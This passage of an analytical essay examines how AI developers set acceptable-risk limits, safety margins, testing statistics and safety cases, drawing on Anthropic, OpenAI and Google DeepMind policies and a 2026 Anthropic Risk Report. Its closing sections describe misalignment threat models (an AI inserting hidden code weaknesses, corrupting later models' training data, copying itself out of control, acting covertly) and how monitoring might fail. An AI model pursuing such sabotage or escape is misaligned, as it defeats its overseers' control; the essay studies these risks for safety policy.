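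They give no figure for biology. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If every chance were 50%, the whole attack would succeed about 1.6% of the time, and a model that made success at one stage certain would double that to about 3.1%. The chance of completing a stage is higher when attackers have more than one way to do it. Most existing tests cover planning and parts of the laboratory work, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with the stages closest to mass casualties. Leaving out the figure was sensible, because multiplying six guesses would have produced a number that looked more scientific than it was.

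### Equal averages, unequal disasters

Two AI models, like Möller's two medicines, could have similar averages but very different worst cases. Suppose one model creates a 1 in 10 chance each year of a poisoning that kills 100 people, and another creates a 1 in a million chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million. Both risks average 10 deaths a year.

poisoning: 0.1 × 100 = 10 expected deaths a year

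pandemic: 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

Under a limit on expected deaths, either both models would be acceptable or neither would, even though the pandemic model's worst case is 100,000 times larger. Over a century, the poisoning model would probably cause about ten attacks, and people would have many chances to learn from them. The pandemic model would have a 99.99% chance of causing none, which would make its safety record look perfect.

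Dutch nuclear regulators tighten the limit on an accident's probability faster than its death toll rises. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch rule allows an accident that kills 10 × N people a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000 divided by N². The limit is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths, so an accident that kills a hundred times as many people must be ten thousand times less likely. If the regulators had considered only expected deaths, it would have to be a hundred times less likely.

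Developers have good reason to set a separate, stricter limit for the largest disasters, even if nobody can show that dividing by N² is exactly right. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would also overwhelm hospitals, disrupt food supplies and perhaps bring down governments, so counting only the direct deaths would understate the harm. If deaths were the only loss, someone who counts every death equally might fairly object that this rule leads to more deaths, because a country could spend a fortune on preventing one huge accident when the same money would prevent more deaths from small ones.

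### Fifty models

A limit for each model does not by itself limit the total risk. Suppose developers release fifty models over several years, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe during its time in use. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 95.1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

so a risk that sounds small for one release becomes about 1 in 20 for all of them. To keep the total at 1%, each model's chance would have to be about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

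The 4.9% figure is for independent risks, and the models' risks may not be independent. If all fifty models shared a weakness that would cause a catastrophe with either every model or none, the total risk would be only 0.1%. The total would be 5% if no two models could both cause a catastrophe, so 4.9% is close to the worst case for fifty models at this level of risk. But 4.9% would be too low if a catastrophe required several models working together, because the risks of the separate models would not include that danger.

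Koessler and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that a company might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious person acquires a biological weapon. How small that risk is depends on how often the company makes such a decision. An annual limit on the total risk from all of a company's models would be better than a limit for each release, which would let the company double its total risk by releasing twice as many models. An annual limit would still not settle how several companies should divide a limit between them.

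### What clean tests can show

A developer might try to show by testing that it meets a limit. Suppose it runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can look for the rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To conclude that it is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails. Demonstrating the aviation limit would take 3 billion hours of flight without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for one aircraft.

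Here "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the tests.

Small tests are even less informative. GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anterola and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

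Running 30,000 trials may be easy for an AI developer, since a computer can send a model that many dangerous requests fairly quickly. Making the trials resemble the real danger is much harder. Thirty thousand versions of the same request give far less evidence than 30,000 independent trials, and attackers look for requests the test left out. Developers can test whether a model answers a dangerous question or escapes a test environment, but they can't run trials to see how many end in a pandemic. The rule of three therefore gives an upper bound only on the rate of one kind of failure under test conditions, and the developer has to argue separately about how such failures lead to harm.

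### Should developers give numbers?

Developers have reasons for avoiding numbers. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind they worry about, so there are no base rates. OpenAI notes that new risks may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. xAI argued in 2025 that AI differs from fields like aerospace because nobody can anticipate everything people will do with a general-purpose model and most use of AI is private. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about terrorists and society's weak points.

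The lack of base rates is a good reason to distrust any single estimate, but it does not make estimation impossible. Nuclear engineers estimated the chance of a meltdown before many had occurred, by studying how pumps and valves fail. AI developers have less evidence, but they can study how often jailbreaks succeed and how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. The lack of base rates is also a problem for verbal descriptions of risk. If the evidence cannot distinguish a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from a 1 in 10,000 chance, a developer has no basis for calling the risk "reliably low".

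Attackers also adapt, which is why Anthropic does not guarantee its standard for biological weapons. Unlike a pump, an attacker might study the engineers' calculations and look for a way around them, so a failure rate from last month's tests may be useless as soon as somebody shares a new jailbreak. This is a strong argument against treating test results as lasting facts about a model, but a much weaker one against a dated estimate that the developer revises when attackers change their methods. Insurers and intelligence agencies also make forecasts about people who adapt.

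Numbers can also give a false impression of precision. If a company announces a risk of 0.013%, readers may forget that it began as a guess. Publishing a range would help with honest errors, but Koessler and colleagues describe a worse problem, which is that a company has a reason to produce a low estimate if it may release a model only when the estimated risk is below a limit. The uncertainty makes a low estimate easy to produce. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different outside experts estimate separate steps of an attack without seeing the total. Until such safeguards are in place, this incentive is the best argument against letting a risk estimate alone decide a release.

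These objections all concern the estimate of the risk and do not apply in the same way to the limit, which people can settle on before anyone knows whether a particular model exceeds it. A published limit would be useful even if the estimates were rough, because employees and outside experts would know what they were arguing about. They might agree that they cannot tell whether a model is within the limit, which would be worth knowing before a release.

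The usual reply to developers is that they accept some level of risk even if they do not state it as a number. Koessler and colleagues make roughly this point when they write that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" each time they decide to train or release a model. Declining to estimate a risk does not make it smaller, so the reply succeeds against any developer that treats giving no number as the cautious choice.

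But executives may not be hiding an exact limit, because they may not have one. They might release a model at a risk of 1 in a million, refuse at 1 in 10, and have no settled view about 1 in 5,000. They might also accept more risk from a model that could cure diseases than from one that makes better advertisements. Writing down a limit would be useful not only as disclosure but also because it would force them to decide on one.

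A developer could start with a rough limit, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, and a wide estimate of the risk, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. It would then have to decide whether a model can count as safe when only the low end of the estimate meets the limit.

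## How much margin is kept for uncertainty?

Engineers also have to approve designs when the low end of an estimate looks safe and the high end does not. They usually build in more protection than the best estimate calls for. Hansson describes four principles of safe design that engineers rely on, and all four can help even when nobody can say how likely an accident is.

### Four principles of safe design

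Inherently safe design means removing a danger instead of containing it. For example, it is better to build with fireproof material than to use flammable material and keep it cool. With a safety factor, an engineer makes a structure stronger than the expected load requires. Negative feedback makes a system shut itself down when something goes wrong, as a dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep. Multiple independent barriers are protections arranged in series, so that if one fails, the next is still intact.

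These methods protect against causes that nobody predicted. Fireproof material resists a fire whether it starts from a cigarette, a faulty wire or something the builder never thought of. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. By the usual standards of risk analysis, the full set of barriers is unnecessary, because the calculated chance of a leak is tiny without it. But if a canister fails for a reason missing from the calculations, the clay may still hold the waste.

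AI developers can use all four principles. They can leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data, pause training automatically when a test gives an alarming result, and put several safeguards between an attacker and a useful answer. As with aircraft systems, these safeguards help much less if one trick defeats them all. The closest thing to a safety factor in the developers' frameworks is a capability threshold set below the point where danger is thought to begin.

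### A beam built for three times its load

A safety factor is the largest load a structure can bear without failing, divided by the load it will actually carry. Suppose a beam will carry at most 10 tonnes and an engineer designs it to hold 30, a safety factor of 3. Then three things go wrong. The owner installs heavier machines, which raises the load to 15 tonnes. The steel turns out to be a fifth weaker than the supplier promised, and the engineer's formula turns out to overlook an effect that takes away another quarter of the strength. The beam can now hold

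30 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 18 tonnes

and it stays up. With a safety factor of 2 it would have held only 12 tonnes and collapsed. The engineer did not have to predict any of the three problems or estimate how likely they were.

According to Hansson, standard accounts list five things that safety factors compensate for: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers could in principle handle the first two with probabilities, because they can measure how loads and materials vary. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and Hansson also gives the possibility of such mistakes as the reason for putting lifeboats on the "unsinkable" ship.

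Even the first two are difficult, because the failures that matter are rare. Suppose tests on a type of steel part give an average strength of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 20. Two common statistical curves, the lognormal and the gamma, fit these results about equally well. About 15% of parts are weaker than 80 under the lognormal and about 16% under the gamma, and a few hundred tests would not reveal the difference. But the chance that a part is weaker than 40 is about 1 in 330,000 under the lognormal and 1 in 21,000 under the gamma. An engineer who needs to know how often such weak parts occur has to pick a curve almost arbitrarily, so making the part stronger is simpler and probably safer.

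Some engineers use "safety margin" more narrowly, to mean a difference instead of a ratio. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Both kinds of margin protect only against the failure they were set for. A beam with a safety factor of 3 against bending out of shape may need another factor against metal fatigue. Similarly, a wide margin on an AI developer's biology tests doesn't protect against cyberattacks.

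### The margins developers keep

The EU Code requires its signatories to keep a safety margin but lets them choose its size. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical thresholds, meant to catch a model that might reach a critical threshold before the company's next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company works out how close the model is to the critical one and prepares a response, which usually means adding safeguards.

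Google DeepMind calls the gap between the two thresholds a "safety buffer" but does not give its size, which can grow or shrink. If models are improving faster than expected, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. It may also move the alert threshold to keep the buffer "appropriate" if a model sets off the alert but turns out to be far from dangerous. This is sensible if the alert was too sensitive. But a company in a hurry would also raise the threshold just after a model reached it, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two cases apart without knowing the buffer's size.

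Google also has to allow for attackers who try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to put in much more effort than it does. There, it can also look at how much its models have sped up its own work.

OpenAI treats any measured ability as a lower bound and promises "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Its one example is that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. The example shows that OpenAI tends towards caution when it is unsure, but not how far below a threshold a model has to be before OpenAI can rule out a crossing.

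### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic used to set a numerical buffer. Its first policy, from September 2023, measured the buffer in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. For example, a company doubles its effective compute if it keeps its computing power the same but adopts a method that needs half as much to get the same result.

Anthropic planned to test a model every time its effective compute grew fourfold, even partway through training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold gap between the warning and the danger.

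Anthropic made the sixfold buffer larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could safely continue while the tests were running. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so that the tests give a warning from 100 units. In the worst case, the company tests the model at 99 units, just too early for a warning, and next tests it at 396 units. The tests now give a warning, and the model's effective compute could still grow by about half before it became dangerous. If the company tested only after every eightfold increase, the model would already be dangerous by the next test, at 792 units. If a model set off the warning and the necessary security was not ready, the company would pause training.

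Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. It explained in its list of changes that specific methods may become outdated as researchers make new discoveries. It also judged that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" a model needs, although it still hoped to make such predictions one day. Instead of setting a number, it required its testers to match the effort it expected from attackers and to estimate informally how further training and research would change a model's results on the same tests.

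Two related changes help explain the decision. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or give a warning much too early, and the most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one beforehand.

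The 2024 policy kept some margin. Anthropic still had to show that a model was "sufficiently" far below a threshold, with some allowance for someone stealing or modifying it in the following months. For a model only just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also allow less than the usual fourfold growth before the next step. But the policy left two executives to judge whether a model was far enough below the threshold. The current policy does not set a numerical buffer either.

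Anthropic was right that nobody could justify six rather than five or ten, but that alone is a weak reason to have no number. In the 1860s, when engineers knew far less about metals than they do now, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a safety factor of 2 for metal under tension. People who are unsure how large a margin they need would normally choose a larger one rather than leave it unspecified.

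A better argument for Anthropic's decision is that engineers can load sample beams until they break, but nobody had a comparable way to find out how much effective compute makes a model dangerous. The sixfold gap stated in the policy might really have been twofold or fiftyfold, and relying on a false number can be worse than having none.

### What a margin needs

To check whether a margin is large enough, a developer needs a scale for measuring it, a failure point to measure from, and some idea of how fast the model is approaching that point.

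Tonnes are a good scale for a beam's load because 30 tonnes is three times as much as 10, but test scores don't allow such ratios. A model that answers 80% of biology questions correctly isn't twice as dangerous as one that answers 40%, and the last few questions may be the only ones that matter to an attacker. Effective compute does allow ratios, but Anthropic said that how to measure it was an open research question.

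OpenAI has suggested another scale. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when models reach agreed thresholds. This is close to Anthropic's original idea, since cross-entropy loss, the measure Anthropic gave as an example in 2023, is the logarithm of perplexity. A shared scale would make it easier to compare companies, but it would not show where on the scale a model becomes able to help a novice make a pathogen.

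That failure point has been hard to find, even for models that may be near it. *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. If the failure point is somewhere in a wide zone, a developer should measure its margin from the near edge, because measuring from the middle may leave no margin at all.

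### When progress doubles

How long a safety margin lasts depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on a test of dangerous abilities and somehow knows that danger begins at 80. It tests every six months, and scores have been rising by 10 points between tests, so it sets an alert at 70 to leave a buffer of six months' progress. The table shows what happens if scores keep rising at this rate, and if the rate doubles after month 12.

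| Month | Score at the usual pace | Score if progress doubles after month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | 55 | 55 |
| 12 | 65 | 65 |
| 18 | 75: alert, still below danger | 85: alert, already past danger |

At the usual pace the buffer works. If the pace doubles, the model passes 80 about halfway through month 17, and the developer finds out six weeks later. An alert at 60, or an extra test at month 15, would have caught the model in time. Google DeepMind allows for both, but the developer has to know that it needs them. At month 12 every result so far shows a rise of 10 points per interval, so the developer learns of the faster pace only from the test that shows the model has already passed 80. Other signs, such as how quickly the developer's own researchers are working, might give an earlier warning.

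The alert at 70 was too high even at the usual pace if the developer needed time to respond. A safe buffer has to cover the progress a model makes between tests and while the developer prepares safeguards. It also has to cover any ability that the testers failed to draw out:

buffer = rate × (time between tests + time to respond) + hidden ability

If safeguards take three months to prepare and attackers can get 5 points more out of a model than the testers can, the buffer at the usual pace is 15 + 5 = 20 points. At double the pace it is 30 + 5 = 35 points. The alert would then be at 45, which the model in the table had reached at the first test, more than a year before it became dangerous. A developer that paused development as soon as a test triggered the alert would need a smaller buffer, because the model would not improve much while the safeguards were being prepared.

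An example in Anthropic's current policy allows the same calculation for effective compute. If computing power grows threefold in a year and better methods contribute another factor of three, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, two such years fit into one, and effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). A company that tested only every six months would stay within a sixfold buffer at the ordinary rate, with threefold growth between tests, but exceed it at the doubled rate, with ninefold growth.

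Anthropic's original plan partly protected against this by tying tests to fourfold growth as well as to the calendar, so faster growth would have brought the next test forward. But the plan had no good measure of how much fine-tuning and better tools added, so it relied on the calendar for these. A sudden advance in tools could have used up the buffer between two tests.

### Crossed unless ruled out

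A developer that doesn't know how large its margin should be can decide in advance what to do when it is unsure. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to "act as though" a model had passed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. To show this, the company had to map the likely ways of causing harm, get strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out, and forecast how the results might change before the next full assessment.

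In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against help with weapons, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The previous model had not needed them, but Anthropic said Opus 4 did so much better on the main tests that the company could not rule out that it needed them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports a similar verdict on the company's Astra model, which OpenAI later judged to have crossed the threshold.

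The "crossed unless ruled out" rule mainly protects people against tests that miss a dangerous ability. It also gives companies a reason to test properly, because poor tests leave them with more safeguards to pay for. If a model counted as harmless until somebody proved otherwise, a company could avoid expensive safeguards by testing less.

It is also useful when nobody can estimate the probability well. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent a loss of $20 billion if the model turned out to be dangerous. The safeguards are worth buying if the chance that the model is dangerous is greater than 1 in 1,000. Experts who cannot agree whether that chance is 2% or 30% can still agree to buy them. They would need a better estimate if the danger were unlikely or the safeguards very expensive.

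However, nobody can apply the rule literally because, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2023, it is not possible to put a true upper limit on what a model can do. A strict reader could conclude that every capable model has crossed every threshold. Companies therefore need a standard for how much evidence is enough to rule something out. Anthropic's standard in 2024 was that a model must be unlikely to reach the threshold unless there were surprising advances in widely available ways of improving it. OpenAI's governance framework does not specify a standard, so the rule may be strict or lax depending on how much evidence the company requires.

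The safeguards also have drawbacks. Anthropic expected its new classifiers to need moderately more computing and to block some legitimate requests, so a biologist might lose access to harmless help because of a danger that doesn't exist. Constantin reports a computing overhead of about 20% for the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. Anthropic said it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if it later ruled out the danger, so some of these drawbacks are reversible.

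A precautionary verdict also persuades few people outside the company. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to convince other companies and governments to act. But "we could not rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for making competitors spend money. If developers say this about every new model, people may stop treating a crossed threshold as significant.

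### Doubt about the safeguards

Treating a model as dangerous determines which requirements apply to it, but not whether its safeguards meet them. Suppose two companies both treat a biology model as having crossed the threshold. In realistic tests, one company's safeguards stop 999 of 1,000 attempts to get help with a pathogen, and the other's stop 900. Both have complied equally with the rule to treat the model as dangerous, although attackers succeed a hundred times as often against the second company.

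An equally cautious rule for safeguards would assume that they fail unless the developer can show that they work. Anthropic had a similar rule in 2024. It required a separate assessment of the safeguards, and if the company could not show that they were good enough, it had to restrict the model's release and further training. But Anthropic did not specify how many hours experts should spend trying to break the safeguards, or what results would count as a pass. It argued that the right pass mark depended on other things, such as how quickly the company could detect and fix a jailbreak.

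OpenAI and Google DeepMind require safeguards to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the safeguard sections of OpenAI's policy generally do not state a level of assurance, meaning how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI later promised "appropriate safety margins" that cover the remaining risk, but did not state their size. The company could therefore be very cautious in deciding that a model is dangerous and much less cautious in deciding that its safeguards are sufficient.

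## What must a developer show, and how convincingly?

A company has two main ways to show that its product is safe enough. It can follow a preset list of controls, or it can argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A building inspector who checks a staircase for a handrail is using a list. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the second approach, called a safety case, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to show that its plant meets it.

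Lists are easy to check, but whoever writes one has to know beforehand what can go wrong and what will prevent it. Anthropic started with lists and has moved towards arguments.

### The end of preset safety levels

Early versions of Anthropic's policy defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each with a list of required controls. In October 2024 the company loosened the list for the third level, ASL-3, and specified the standard its safeguards had to meet rather than the details of each one. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its current protections, but it sets no levels for more capable future models because it found that listing their controls in advance was "overly rigid". For those models it specifies what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

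Replacing lists of required safeguards with arguments makes sense for dangers that nobody has dealt with yet. A list from 2023 might require a filter that a later jailbreak makes useless, and a company could meet the requirement without being any safer. But outsiders can fairly easily check whether a company has installed a filter, while experts can disagree for years about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, a company that replaces its lists with arguments also gives itself more discretion.

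### A short safety case

A safety case has a claim, evidence, an argument that connects them, and stated assumptions. Suppose a developer wants to release the biology model to the public with safeguards. A very short case, with invented figures, might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In its first six months, public access to the model adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the chance that a novice carries out a biological attack |
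| Argument | A novice would need dozens of correct answers over several weeks. The safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, and monitors notice users who keep trying |
| Evidence | Experts made 3,000 varied attempts and got no useful answer. When staff posed as attackers on 200 accounts, the monitors caught 196 |
| Assumptions | The safeguards screen all traffic. Nobody has stolen the weights. Real attackers are no more skilled than the testers |

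The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the rule of three suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests succeed. That has no clear bearing on attacks until somebody explains why a novice would need many answers. If one answer could remove the only obstacle a particular novice faces, the safety case fails even though every test result is correct. Feakins and colleagues found this kind of gap in a published safety case for cyberattack, where no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks.

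Writing the case down also shows where it needs more work. The monitors missed 4 of 200 accounts, or 2%. At that rate, if ten novices made a serious attempt, the chance that at least one would escape notice is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The developer therefore has to show that a novice who escapes notice would still almost certainly fail, and the table doesn't yet include evidence of that.

This case relies on controls. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer might instead argue that a model is unable to cause the harm, or that it is able to but can be trusted not to. Inability is usually the simplest of these to argue, but developers lose that option as models improve.

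Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of choices its engineers made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. If the developer of the biology model had started its case before training, it might have left dangerous material out of the training data. By the time the model is finished, the company has spent the money and wants a particular answer. The result can be what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. The safety documentation that OpenAI is planning for frontier training runs would at least start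 earlier.

### How low, and how sure

The claim in the table describes how low the risk is, but not how confident anyone should be that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare the claim to a forecaster's prediction of a sunny day, and confidence in the claim to the forecaster's record of getting such predictions right 95% of the time.

For very small risks, the second number can matter more than the first. Let c be the chance that the safety argument is sound, r the risk if it is sound, and s the risk if it isn't. Then

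total risk = c × r + (1 − c) × s

If c is 95%, r is 1 in 10,000 and s is 1 in 100, the total is about 0.0006, or 1 in 1,700, roughly six times the claimed risk. Better safeguards that cut r to 1 in a million would reduce the total only to about 1 in 2,000. Raising confidence in the argument to 99.5% instead would reduce it to about 1 in 6,700. A developer that already claims a tiny risk should therefore spend most of its effort on the ways its argument could be wrong.

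High confidence is hard to reach, because an argument with many parts can fail at any of them. Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment of a safety case for cyberattack, with seven parts that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If they were 95% confident in each part, they could be only about 70% confident in the conclusion. They think it would be very hard to justify 99.3% for judgements about the future, and a complete case would have many more parts. Separate arguments for the same conclusion would help. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is only 4%. But a team that writes both arguments may well overlook the same problem in each.

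Barrett and colleagues found it hard to establish figures for confidence, which partly supports developers who could object that any such figure would be made up. But they also found that trying to estimate the figures improved the case, because it showed which doubts mattered most. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play the part of a panel of experts. This might make the estimates less arbitrary, but reproducible estimates may still be wrong.

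Frontier AI has no equivalent of the car industry's ISO 26262, so each developer decides for itself when it has checked enough.

### What each company has to produce

Anthropic's standard is a "strong argument", though it does not define "strong". The argument must cover more as the model's abilities grow. For known chemical and biological weapons, it must cover attacks by individuals and fairly small teams. For novel weapons, it must also cover attacks by well-funded teams. For a model that could automate AI research, it must cover malicious employees, including the company's chief executive, as well as users backed by powerful states. Where a misaligned model could do great damage, the developer should argue that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic accepts that this argument may at first be simple and rely on the model's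 limited abilities.

Google DeepMind is more specific about the form. At its critical thresholds it requires a safety case, which it defines as "an assessable argument". The argument may draw on the same factors as the rest of the company's residual risk assessment. The company needs a safety case for release outside Google and, if the threshold concerns AI research rather than misuse, also for high-risk internal uses, such as building Google's security systems. It admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

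OpenAI documents its justification for accepting the risk, including foreseeable "conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For models under EU law, it promises to update its report if something materially undermines that justification. Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, riskier uses of the model within OpenAI's own systems, and a serious incident. It also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. These conditions serve much the same purpose as the assumptions in the table, and they may be the most useful part of OpenAI's procedure. Its "holistic judgment" of a model's capabilities is harder for an outsider to check than an explicit argument.

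Together the three companies ask for most of what a good safety case needs, but none specifies how confident it has to be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found in late 2025 that vague commitments made it hard to assess whether a company's planned responses were adequate. The highest overall score in the paper was 34%, for Anthropic's earlier policy.

### The August 2026 Risk Report on weapons

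On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on its models as of July 15. It covers chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and the automation of research. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), goes through the report's arguments one by one.

Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups could already make known weapons, so it worries mainly about weaker groups and relies on classifiers to keep them from getting help. Novel weapons could also tempt well-resourced groups, but Anthropic argues that a catastrophe would take several unlikely steps. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic roughly estimates a 1% to 10% chance that each threat actor tries, a 1% to 10% chance that each attempt succeeds, and, after a success, a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and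 1 in 500 for each actor. Ten such actors would bring the total to between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates that Mowshowitz mentions.

Anthropic rated the risk low for both kinds of weapon, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). "Low" fairly describes the probability, but less so the expected harm. The top estimate, 1 in 50 per decade, is about 0.2% a year, and Anthropic thinks the damage could be at least ten times that of COVID-19. Anthropic calculates that a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. By the same arithmetic, the top estimate implies twice as much expected damage, though a model's contribution to that risk could be much smaller.

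Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance that someone with such a weapon would use it or let it escape. Mowshowitz also doubts Anthropic's view that a single conversation with a model is unlikely to help much, because a group stuck on one problem may need only one answer.

Anthropic also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological classifiers did not run on traffic from certain contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The exchanges involved about 50,000 people and were labelled as internal use. Anthropic's main concern was that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The short safety case above assumes that the safeguards screen all traffic, which would have been false for those eleven months.

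### The August 2026 Risk Report on misalignment

Anthropic's argument about misalignment has a more formal structure. The danger is that an AI system might, for example, insert hidden weaknesses into code, corrupt the training data of later models, or copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic divides the risk into three types and treats each as a product:

risk = P₁H₁U₁ + P₂H₂U₂ + P₃H₃U₃

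where P is the probability that the type of misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that monitoring and other defences fail to stop. Anthropic makes these claims about each type.

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Will defences stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
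| Unknown and severe, only in certain situations | Expected harm low, with less confidence | Likely |

To support these claims, Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that it has considered the right threats, and that the risk of somebody misaligning a model on purpose is low.

The structure usefully makes the argument easier to criticise. Mowshowitz objects that if a model were misaligned across many situations and Anthropic had not noticed, its defences would probably not be working either. So P and U in the second row are not independent, and whatever made the estimate of P wrong would probably make the estimate of U wrong too. Anthropic also acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert abilities did. Since the risk from deliberate misalignment is "low", the total risk cannot be "very low".

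Anthropic nevertheless thought its arguments would probably still support "very low". It chose "low" because it had become less certain, partly as a result of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Its earlier ratings had hardly varied. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic called it "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described the August rating as a rise in the estimated risk. The change at least partly reflected lower confidence, which a one-word rating cannot distinguish from higher risk. Anthropic could have made the distinction by writing "probably very low, but we are less sure than we were in February".

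The words have no fixed meaning either. Anthropic has not tied "very low", "low" and "medium" to probabilities, so when it retroactively changed one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low" in August, readers could not tell from the words how large the correction was.

### Who has to be convinced

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report and collect internal criticism before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer rule on it. The two executives send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects much of the board. Neither the board nor the Trust has to approve the report unless comparisons with rivals' models play a major role in its argument. At least 200 employees see the full text and can raise concerns, and Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy.

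Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also ask for a review, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and can publish their disagreements, but they receive the report after the executives have approved it and cannot stop a release. A yearly outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

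Anthropic has sometimes done more than the policy requires. For its pilot report, it let METR and an internal team read all the redacted passages, and it published both reviews (Anthropic, 2025).

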